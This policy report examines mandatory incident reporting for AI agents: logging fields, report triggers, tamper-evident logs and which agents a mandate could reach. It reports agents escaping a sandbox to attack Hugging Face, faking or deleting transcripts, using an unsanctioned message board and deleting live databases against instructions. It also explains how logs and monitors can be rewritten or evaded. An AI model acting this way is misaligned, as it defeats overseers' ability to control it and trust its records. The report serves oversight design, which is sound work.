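A bill from June 2026 would have fit the Hugging Face case much better than SB 53 does. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act about three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), developers would have to notify the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering certain incidents, and the department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. Reportable incidents include a model trying to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and incidents involving cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

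Unlike the state laws, the bill would count an attempt to evade oversight even if it hurt nobody. As in the state laws, the reporting deadline would run from when an incident is discovered. PYMNTS describes no requirement to build in any means of discovering incidents.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have included incident reporting in broader proposals. Their discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also from June, would send reports of critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Their FRONTIER Act would combine reporting with independent audits and risk-management rules for certain large developers, according to RadarFirst, a company that sells incident-management software. Moran thinks a reporting bill has a better chance on its own. He may be right, but all these bills face the same January deadline as the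 SELF DRIVE Act.

After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. A few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government.

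No incident-reporting statute backs the demand, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored it. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

The most carefully worked-out federal text is voluntary. In mid-October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to Hoefer's summary, the guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI) as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. The definition applies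 even if nobody outside the company is affected.

This definition is much better than SB 53's for catching problems early. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly have met it as soon as the agents left the sandbox, before they touched anyone else's servers. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident too. The guidance also defines a control near miss, an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one, and sets up channels for sharing both incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

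If an outsider hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, the event doesn't count as a control incident, because the agent was following an adversary's orders. This exclusion could cause trouble for reporting, though it makes sense for research into why models misbehave. A developer may not know for days whether an agent acted on its own or on hidden instructions, and someone should hear about the event in the meantime. The task force's own process may cover such cases, since its remit includes hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

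The guidance also asks developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause before restarting the system. The faked logs at OpenAI are an obvious reason to ask for tamper resistance. The guidance comes closer than any of the laws to describing the records that automatic reporting would need, but a person still has to decide to share those records.

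### The agent that deletes the invoices

Most of this attention has gone to frontier models that escape from tests. None of the rules described here would cover the incident in which the dental clinics' agent deleted two years of invoices while doing routine work for a paying customer.

SB 53 wouldn't require a report of the clinics' incident, because nobody was injured and the agent didn't deceive its developer. The EU AI Act wouldn't either, because clearing test data isn't a high-risk use and one clinic chain's lost invoices probably don't amount to serious harm to property. The October guidance covers training and evaluation, but the clinics' agent was in ordinary use. The harness vendor is the company most likely to hold a useful trace, but it has no duty under the state laws because it isn't a frontier developer. If the agent ran on a model with freely downloadable weights, the model's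 developer might not know that the clinics were using it.

If the same AI agent deletes live data at 300 small businesses, none of the current rules requires anyone to collect those incidents in one place. Each business will see only its own loss, which may not deserve a regulator's time by itself. NHTSA has combined incident records for robotaxis, including incidents as minor as a $600 scrape against a parked van.

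## What should an AI agent record, and what should trigger a report?

If a law covered the dental clinics' deleted invoices, the harness would need to keep a detailed trace of the agent's work for a limited time, preserve the trace whenever something looked suspicious, and send a short notice when a stricter check found a probable incident. Most of the recording takes few resources, but deciding when to send a notice is hard because serious incidents are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Someone other than the agent's operator also needs to keep a second record, because even an unaltered log can omit the event that matters.

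### Working back from the causes

What to record depends on what investigators need to find out. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups, adapting methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. System factors are problems that an agent carries from one job to the next, such as flawed training data, a bug in the harness, or a badly written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Contextual factors are specific to one job, such as vague instructions, a broken tool, or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. "Cognitive" describes the agent's observable behavior and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

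The clinics' loss could have had any of these causes, or several at once:

| Possible cause | Group | Evidence that would reveal it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update made the model readier to use passwords it finds | System | Change logs, tests of the old and new versions | Model developer |
| The harness cut off a warning before it reached the model | System | Logs of what the harness received and passed on | Harness vendor |
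| "Old test data" didn't say which databases | Context | The user's instruction | Harness vendor |
| The live database had "test" in its name | Context | Tool outputs, the state of the database | Harness vendor and clinics |
| The model overlooked the recent dates on the invoices | Cognitive | The model's inputs and reasoning | Harness vendor or model developer |
| The model treated a working password as permission | Cognitive | The model's reasoning and actions | Harness vendor or model developer |

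Each cause needs a different fix. The clinics can rename a database in a minute, but that won't help the next customer if the real cause was an update to the model.

Researchers disagree about whether to record the model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a task before acting. Ezell and colleagues would keep it because it can point to causes in all three groups, though they warn that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that leaves the reasoning out, on the grounds that it varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Even an unreliable explanation would probably help an investigator who wants to know why the agent trusted a password, so a sensible compromise is to keep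 the reasoning in the full trace where contracts allow and leave it out of the notice.

### What the harness can and can't see

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording groups of agents, identifies five points where a recorder can observe an agent: when it calls the model, calls a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory, or delegates work. The harness normally handles all five, so it is the natural place for a recorder.

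Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype saves eight things about each action:

- the action the model proposed
- the safety rules that checked it, and their verdicts
- any human approval, including what the person saw on the screen
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the information the agent had drawn on, and whether it was working in a test or live environment
- the versions of the software involved
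- the agent that had delegated the task, if there was one

Recording the proposed command separately from the executed one would expose a harness bug that changed the command before it ran. Fixed fields also make the record easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for safety checks in an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured record returned only that one. A mature commercial logging system would presumably do better than the plain log in this test.

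The harness has no access to the model's training data or to information about how the developer used people's feedback, so most of the evidence on system factors can only come from the developer. The harness may also miss delayed effects. If an agent schedules a script to delete files at midnight, the harness records the scheduling but perhaps not the deletion.

Even an immediate effect can be hard to record. After the clinics' deletion, the database returned only "success". Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. The earlier state matters most for a deletion, because afterward there is nothing left to inspect. Before running the command, the harness would therefore have to count the records and check when they last changed.

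### A notice first, the full trace later

The harness can't keep everything forever, so it would keep a rolling buffer, in which new entries replace the oldest. When a trigger fires, the harness would copy the trace of the suspicious run to separate storage so that it isn't overwritten. Cars' event data recorders work similarly, but a few seconds of data is enough for a crash. An agent may find a password hours before misusing it, so the harness should save the whole run.

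A company running a large agent service could afford to store the basic record. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder takes 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per action, so a service with 10 million runs a day and 100 actions per run would need about 512 gigabytes a day. Full copies of every web page and document the agents read would take up much more.

After freezing the trace, the harness would send a short notice. Some EU cybersecurity laws already split reporting into stages like this. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, cites the NIS2 directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and generally a final report within a month. A harness could send its notice in seconds. For the clinics' deletion, the notice might look like this (the values are invented):

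| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Notice | 0417, version 1 |
| Time of event | November 3, 2026, 14:22:07 UTC |
| Time of detection | November 3, 2026, 14:22:09 UTC |
| Trigger | Deletion of a database that had changed in the past week |
| Action | Delete database "billing_test" |
| Result | Success; 18,240 records gone |
| Source of access | Password from a configuration file, not from the user |
| Human approval | User approved the overall task at 13:58, but not this deletion |
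| Software | Model 4.1, harness 2.8.3, database tool 1.6 |
| Harm | Unknown; nobody has checked for a backup |
| Personal data | Probably in the deleted records; none in this notice |
| Full trace | 212 actions, in the harness vendor's storage until May 2, 2027 |
| Fingerprint of trace | 9c41...e07b |

The trigger in this example treats recent changes as a sign of live data. It would have caught the deletion if the clinics' billing software was still copying invoices into the database. It would also fire on a test database that somebody had used on Monday.

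The notice records facts, and someone judges later whether they meet the legal threshold. Harm can be marked "unknown", just as a company under the Order files what it has and explains the gaps. The harm field also separates real losses from newly discovered weaknesses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 public cases, lists as a real loss the case of a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to make changes. In another case, EchoLeak, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. The registry classifies that attack as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

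The approval field needs to record exactly what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of an agent that emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in a chat window. Company policy requires a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, but the server that issues permissions has no such permission on file. The click shows only that somebody confirmed something, and no log can show what that person understood.

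A short notice can't explain why an incident happened, so investigators will sometimes need the full trace. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. Public accounts described the attack, but to find out why Copilot complied, investigators would need the email used in it, the prompts and outputs that followed, the model's reasoning, and a record of what Microsoft changed in its fix. Ezell and colleagues would include redacted logs, exact software versions and basic tool details in the incident report itself.

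### No finished common format

An authority can compare notices from different vendors only if the fields mean the same thing in each. The closest thing to a shared format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project whose formats many companies use to monitor ordinary software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardize the names of fields such as the agent's version, the model, the conversation and the type of error.

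But they make the most useful evidence optional. A harness records the user's messages, the model's outputs and the system prompt only if someone turns these fields on, and OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treat search queries and retrieved documents the same way. With the default settings, the record of the clinics' run might show which agent ran, which model it used, that it processed 48,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) and that it finished without an error. The standard fields for an agent's run don't include human approval.

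The format is also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release as of August 21. Zhao reports that, as of late September, an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. Zhao also examined a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and found that its minimum fields for an agent's log include the action the agent requested. They omit details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met this minimum could show that the clinics' agent had deleted a database but not which one.

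Europe still has time to fix this, because the AI Act's logging duty starts on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A mandate could also come before a complete standard exists, by specifying the dozen or so fields of the notice and leaving the format of the full trace open.

### Choosing a trigger

The simplest triggers are definite actions, such as deleting data, moving money, or logging in to an outside system. A rule can spot most of these in the agent's tool calls without understanding the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's incident log. Anthropic's coding agents had deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database.

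Hard events are easy to detect, but it is much harder to tell which ones the user authorized. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an AI classifier decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the classifier had let through. In most of them, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The clinics' request to clear out old test data is just as ambiguous.

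An operator's override, such as a refusal to let the agent run a command, is a sign of a near miss that is easy to record. But people refuse too rarely for this to work well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, but most of these rejections are probably ordinary disagreements about how to do the work.

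Anthropic also tested whether 1,053 paid testers would block a clearly dangerous command, which appeared in one permission request per session. The testers blocked it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. Still, a lack of overrides is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

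User complaints have the opposite problem, because people often complain about things that aren't incidents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for moments when the developer visibly pushed back. About 90 percent of these episodes made extra work for the developer and reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. If every objection triggered a report, most reports would be about annoyances.

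Formal complaints are more useful after some filtering. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) used AI models to narrow bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to 789 candidates. Human reviewers then confirmed 547 of them, or 69 percent, as safety problems. But these reports often leave out the user's prompts. A complaint form that attached the session's identifier would let the developer find the trace, and Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's feedback process already lets users include one. Even with such a form, the clinics' accountant would have complained seven weeks late.

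Classifiers that read traces are the most flexible option because they can use both what the user asked for and what the agent did. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages, because the agent's explanation of why a dangerous action was fine might lead the classifier to a bad decision.

The classifier has two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and errs toward blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Among 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, the filter wrongly flagged 8.5 percent, and the second stage cut this to 0.4 percent. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. The 17 percent comes from only 52 actions, so the true share could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic built the classifier to block actions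 before they run, but a similar one could trigger reports, recording each correctly blocked action as a near miss.

### A hundred thousand alarms a day

Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million runs a day, of which 100 are incidents. A classifier reads every run and flags 90 percent of the incidents and 1 percent of the harmless runs. That produces 90 correct alarms and 99,999 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in 1,112 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking a single day's alarms takes about 8,300 hours, or a day's work for more than 1,000 people.

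This problem arises because incidents are rare, so catching more of them hardly helps. A classifier that caught all 100 incidents would still produce the same 99,999 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about nine in a million.

A second stage of review helps a lot. Anthropic's second stage kept about 5 percent of the filter's false alarms and 89 percent of its correct detections. At those rates, the developer would get 4,786 alarms a day, 80 of them real, instead of 100,089.

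Applying the classifier only to runs that include a hard event also cuts false alarms. Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million runs include a deletion, a payment or a login to an outside system, and 80 of the 100 incidents occur in those runs.

| Runs the classifier reads | Stages of review | Real incidents flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | One | 90 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,112 |
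| All 10 million | Two | 80 | 4,706 | 1 in 60 |
| 200,000 with a hard event | One | 72 | 1,999 | 1 in 29 |
| 200,000 with a hard event | Two | 64 | 94 | 2 in 5 |

With both methods, two people could check all 158 alarms in a day, though the developer would miss 36 of the 100 incidents. That is poor for a safety system but far better than waiting for complaints.

False alarm rates in practice may well be higher than in this example, because Anthropic measured its rates per action and an agent's run can include many actions. If a run has 50 actions and each has an independent 0.4 percent chance of a false alarm, about 18 percent of harmless runs will trigger at least one false alarm. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, the classifier blocks something in about 10 percent of sessions. Some of those blocks are surely correct, but at that rate, a rule that sent a notice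 for every blocked action would produce notices from 1 million of the 10 million runs.

The second stage also discards real incidents, and random checks are unlikely to reveal this. In the example with all 10 million runs, it discards 95,303 alarms, of which 10 are real. A person who reread 500 of them would probably find none. Planting simulated incidents and counting how many get through would work better, as would comparing later complaints with the discarded alarms.

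The developer can limit the damage from these errors by using a loose trigger to freeze traces and a strict one to send notices. A false alarm that only freezes a trace uses some storage, but no one has to read the trace. In the example, the harness would save all 100,089 flagged traces and send notices only for the alarms that the second stage kept. If the clinics' deletion was among the discarded alarms, its trace would still exist when the accountant called. But the company would also keep data for longer about many users who had done nothing wrong.

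The developer would also need to decide which alarms to handle first. Anthropic has used a model to grade flagged sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database rates 7 for severity. These scales match the two parts of the definition of an incident, harm and lack of authorization, so they would work well for ranking alarms.

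### Proving that nobody altered the log

A company may want to change a trace that makes it look bad, and an agent may try to change one too. Brömme notes that investigators of the Hugging Face attack documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts, but reported only limited success at faking tool calls. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and changing a single character of the data produces a different hash.

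*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version of the chain. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Suppose entry 43 in the clinics' trace records the deletion, and someone later changes "delete" to "read". Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that entry 43's hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 44.

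However, someone who controls the whole log can change entry 43 and then recompute every hash after it. As *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out, only a hash stored outside the system can expose such a rewrite. The harness can therefore regularly send its latest hash, which contains none of the trace's content, to an outside party that records when the hash arrived.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry held a copy of its hash. Sealing the events in batches of 100 made those changes detectable. Neither method could detect a complete alternative version of the log, but comparison with outside hashes exposed it every time.

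The outside hashes were stored on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a record keeper. A mandate could name the record keeper, so an ordinary time-stamping service would probably be enough.

These techniques are well established but rarely used in agents. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed protect against undetected changes.

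An outside time stamp proves that a record existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true. Brömme warns that a compromised system could suppress the real event and time-stamp a harmless substitute.

### What an unaltered log can leave out

A log can also pass every check and still be incomplete. Zhao proves this with two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases and all the hashes match, so nobody can tell from the log alone which history is true. An auditor can therefore use a log to prove that an agent broke the rules, if it contains even one unauthorized email, but not to prove that the agent followed them.

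Zhao cites a preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain flagged none of them, and a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

*HANSARD* proposes numbering entries separately for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. This helps only on channels that someone monitors. Brömme notes that OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their unsanctioned message board. A recorder that covered only the approved message channels would have shown no gap.

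The best remedy is a second record that the agent and its operator can't edit. Zhao suggests that guidance call for such a record for every type of consequential action, and for regular comparisons with the agent's own log. Mail servers, payment providers and databases often keep suitable logs already. In one of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's log lists three emails and passes every check, while the mail server's log lists four. Comparing the logs reveals the missing email but doesn't show who sent it, because a person may have used the same account.

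The clinics would have a similar problem. Their database server might well have logged the deletion, but under the account whose password the agent had borrowed. An investigator would need the server's log to prove that the deletion happened and the harness's trace to show that the agent did it.

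## Which AI agents could a mandate reach?

A mandate could reach nearly every agent that runs on a company's servers, but very few that run entirely on someone's own computer. The hard cases are agents that businesses assemble from other companies' parts, because the law would have to specify which company must install the telemetry.

### Three ways to run an agent

The dental clinics could have obtained their cleanup agent in three ways, and each would have left the trace in different hands.

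A mandate could reach agents that run on their developers' own servers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of December 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, which works inside a hosted virtual computer. Because OpenAI controls both the model and the harness, it could add telemetry in an update, and users could not remove it.

Businesses can also build agents on a platform that uses another company's model. HubSpot's Breeze, which uses only OpenAI's models, lets customers build agents by filling in templates and choose which actions need a person's approval. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product, in which neither the platform nor its customer can fully see or control what the other contributes. OpenAI sees the calls to its model but not everything the agent then does, so HubSpot is the better company to put under a telemetry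 duty.

Finally, the clinics could have run everything themselves. OpenClaw is a harness that runs on the user's device and takes instructions through messaging apps. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) notes that OpenClaw stores its logs and session records locally. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), whether an installation has any auditing depends on how the user sets it up. If the user pairs OpenClaw with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, no company needs to receive any part of the trace.

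| | Developer's own servers | Business agent on a rented model | Open weights on a private computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ChatGPT Agent | HubSpot Breeze | OpenClaw with a downloaded model |
| Who controls the harness | Developer | Platform, with some settings left to the business | User |
| Who sees the trace | Developer | Mostly the platform; the model's developer sees calls to the model | User |
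| Who could remove telemetry | Developer | Platform | User |
| Who could be fined | Developer | Platform, and perhaps the business | User, if an authority can find them |

A law could still require distributors of a harness like OpenClaw to ship it with telemetry switched on. A determined user could remove the code, but many users never change default settings. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, cites checks from March 2026 that found about 500,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, often through misconfiguration. People who expose a private agent by accident probably won't turn off its telemetry.

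A mandate could also reach some agents that use open-weight models. Companies such as Fireworks AI run open models for paying customers, and OpenRouter passes its customers' requests on to companies that host the models. In both cases, each request comes from an identifiable account. OpenRouter also records whether a model's response ends in a tool call, which helps distinguish agents from chatbots. A mandate should therefore depend on where the model and harness run rather than on whether the weights are public.

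### What people actually run

Agents now account for most of the traffic on OpenRouter. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of OpenRouter's tokens in responses ending in a tool call rose from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later. Total traffic also grew, so the number of agent tokens rose about 200-fold. OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use, and its customers probably include unusually many developers.

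Some of this traffic goes to open models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) cites a 2025 report by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z that found substantial use of them. But the report covers chatbots as well as agents, and it leaves out models run on private computers, which would be hard for a mandate to reach.

The best evidence on what agents can do comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which classified 177,436 public tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41 to 50 percent.

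Most tools that take actions support medium-stakes work such as computer administration, but finance is an exception. Stein found that the number of public servers (small programs that each offer one or more tools) able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

These figures show which tools developers install, not how often agents use them. Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the servers, and the study excludes private tools. A payment tool also works much the same way whether the agent runs on OpenAI's servers or on a home computer, so the study can't show what share of risky use a mandate would cover.

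*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab on New York's RAISE Act, cites this study in its introduction. Matias and Zhang write that half of downloaded "agents" operate in unconstrained environments, but Stein counted downloads of tools, and one agent may use dozens of them.

Matias and Zhang's main argument doesn't depend on that figure. The act covers developers according to how much money and computing power they use to train a model, which is a poor guide to whether an agent built on the model can empty a bank account. Matias and Zhang would instead consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also point out that developers of open models often can't observe incidents, so they want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain.

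That would work well for an agent like Breeze, because the platform has records that the model's developer lacks. It would do much less for open-weight models run on a private computer, where the user may be the only party left in the chain. It would not help with deliberate misuse either. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which local AI models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread, and anyone who released such a worm would turn off its telemetry.

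### When several agents cause one incident

Even if every agent had telemetry, an incident caused by the interaction of several agents could go unreported. Suppose the clinics use a purchasing agent from one firm, their supplier uses a sales agent from another, and their bank uses a payment agent from a third. The purchasing agent repeats any order that nobody confirms within ten minutes. The sales agent invoices each order immediately but waits for the warehouse before confirming it. The payment agent pays any invoice under $500 that matches an order.

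At 6 p.m. on a Friday, just after the warehouse closes, the purchasing agent orders $400 worth of gloves. By 8 a.m. on Monday it has placed 372 orders, and the clinics have paid $148,800.

Each agent followed its rules, and each trace shows only small, permitted actions that succeeded. A trigger based on large payments would miss them all. A trigger based on repeated orders would catch them, but if all three firms had one, the authority might receive three reports and count the same incident three times. If the law required only the firm at fault to report, each firm could blame the other two in good faith, and the authority might receive no reports.

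In a September 2026 paper on security incidents that drew on 23 experts, Pustozerova and colleagues call this kind of failure emergent, meaning that each part may work as expected while the interaction between parts causes the incident. They want reports to record which agents took part, what messages they exchanged, who delegated each action and whose permissions the agents used. They suggest that a component might have to meet tamper-resistant reporting requirements before it can join a group of agents. This would help in the gloves case, because each firm has a record of only its own side of the exchange.

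Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz objected in January 2026 that draft guidelines for Article 73 of the EU's AI Act assumed a single system and a single occurrence (*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*). They point to German fuel stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. It would be hard to say which algorithm caused the incident, or on what day it happened.

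The Order on vehicle crashes offers a better starting point, because companies must report before anyone has determined the cause. An AI law could similarly require every firm whose agent took part in an incident to report it or confirm that another firm has done so. The reports would need a shared reference, such as the order numbers for the gloves, so that the authority could match them. Investigators could work out the cause afterward.

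### Identifying the agent

Firms can coordinate a report only if they know whose agents were involved. They often don't, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), because the victim and the model's host can't easily match their records. The victim sees the harmful actions and perhaps an internet address, while the host has logs tied to a customer's account. When Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems, it had no standard way to tell that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

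One proposed remedy is an agent identifier, a label that an agent attaches to its requests. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the label could point to a record of the agent's developer, user and permissions. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares such labels to the serial numbers that make product recalls possible. An identifier could also link helper agents to the agent that created them, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out. If the purchasing agent had attached an identifier to its glove orders, the supplier would have known which firm to call.

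Few agents had reliable identifiers at the end of 2025. Of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven published stable details that websites could use to recognize them, and six explicitly presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check that they are genuine.

Identifiers work best for agents that make honest mistakes. A malicious user can remove an unsigned label or copy someone else's, and an agent that escapes its harness may also escape the software that adds the label. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, so they might well have had no identifier.

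Banks and other services could refuse requests from unidentified agents. Chan and colleagues see this as a way to reach agents that no deployer controls, including those on private computers. It is probably the best way to reach agents built on open-weight models, because even an agent on a private computer needs a bank to move money. But an agent may evade the check by imitating a person, and strict checks could push users toward a few large companies with approved agents. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the requirement to risky services and supporting open-source tools for adding identifiers.

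Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to its account without requiring agents to identify themselves all the time. An authority plants a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, where a suspicious agent will read it. The model's host then searches its logs from around that time for the phrase and finds the account. In their tests, detection was near-perfect when the agent's operator wasn't trying to evade it. To handle operators who rewrite incoming text, the researchers hide the signal in details that the agent needs for its task.

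This works only while the agent is still active, and only if a host keeps logs of the model's inputs. It could identify the purchasing agent on Monday morning, while the orders were still arriving. It could not identify an agent that had deleted the clinics' invoices seven weeks before the search, or one whose model runs on its owner's computer.

### Incidents that cross borders

An agent's owner, harness, model and victim may all be in different countries. If a Belgian clinic's agent uses an American model to delete a database in Singapore, it isn't obvious which country's reporting deadline applies. Pustozerova and colleagues treat such conflicts as an open problem. A practical rule would be to send the first notice to the authority in the victim's country, since that is usually easier to establish than the cause.

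A few governments could still cover most prominent agents. Companies incorporated in the United States make 21 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, and Chinese companies make five. But authority over a company that sells an agent doesn't extend to everyone who downloads a model. A European regulator could fine an American platform with European customers much more easily than it could make a Chinese developer report on a downloaded model running in someone's home.

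Authorities also need permission to share what they learn. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have suitable confidentiality agreements. Some US state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal AI use. Without confidentiality agreements, five countries could each receive one report of the same defect and not learn that it had occurred elsewhere.

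### Would partial coverage be enough?

Supporters can reasonably reply that a mandate doesn't need to cover every agent if it covers most of the dangerous uses. In 2024, Chan and colleagues argued that companies hosting agents or their models probably accounted for a substantial share of agent activity, because they had the most capable models and were more convenient to use. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index still relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. However, the index selected agents partly for their popularity or developer's size, so it would miss many small private ones.

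Tests of the models' abilities give this reply mixed support. In *AgentFloor* (2026), small open models matched a leading closed model on simpler tool use but lagged on long tasks that required planning. That gives businesses a reason to rent models for their most demanding work. But *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala et al., 2026) tested 26 models on a cybersecurity task and found that an open model could match the best closed ones at less than a tenth of the cost if it had enough turns.

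The agents outside a mandate may also be more prone to incidents. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks that included 263 cases where the right choice was not to act. Closed models recognized these cases more accurately than open ones, by 9.4 percentage points on average and by at least 13.8 points when the action was high-stakes. The open models ran on hosting services, so the test compared the models but did not measure how carefully private users supervise them.

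If agents on private computers did 15 percent of high-stakes work but caused incidents twice as often per task as other agents, they would account for 26 percent of the incidents. These numbers are invented, but they show why a mandate that doesn't reach those agents could cover a smaller share of harm than of use.

Better data would have to come from outside the developers. Banks could ask customers who dispute a payment whether an agent made it and where the agent ran, and insurers could ask the same about lost data. If 240 of 300 randomly chosen serious incidents involved agents on company servers, a mandate could reach about 80 percent of such incidents, give or take five points. Many victims wouldn't know what kind of agent was involved, so investigators would need to trace a sample of the unclear cases rather than exclude them. A result near 80 percent would be a good reason to start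 with hosted agents. If it were near 40 percent, it would make more sense to put the first duties on banks, database hosts and other services that agents act through.

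## What would automatic reports reveal about users, and can that be limited?

Automatic reports would reveal a lot about users if they contained an agent's full trace, and much less if they contained only a short notice with fixed fields. Short notices would still leave some privacy risk, because investigators sometimes need the rest of the trace, and the software that decides when to send a notice may have to read all of it.

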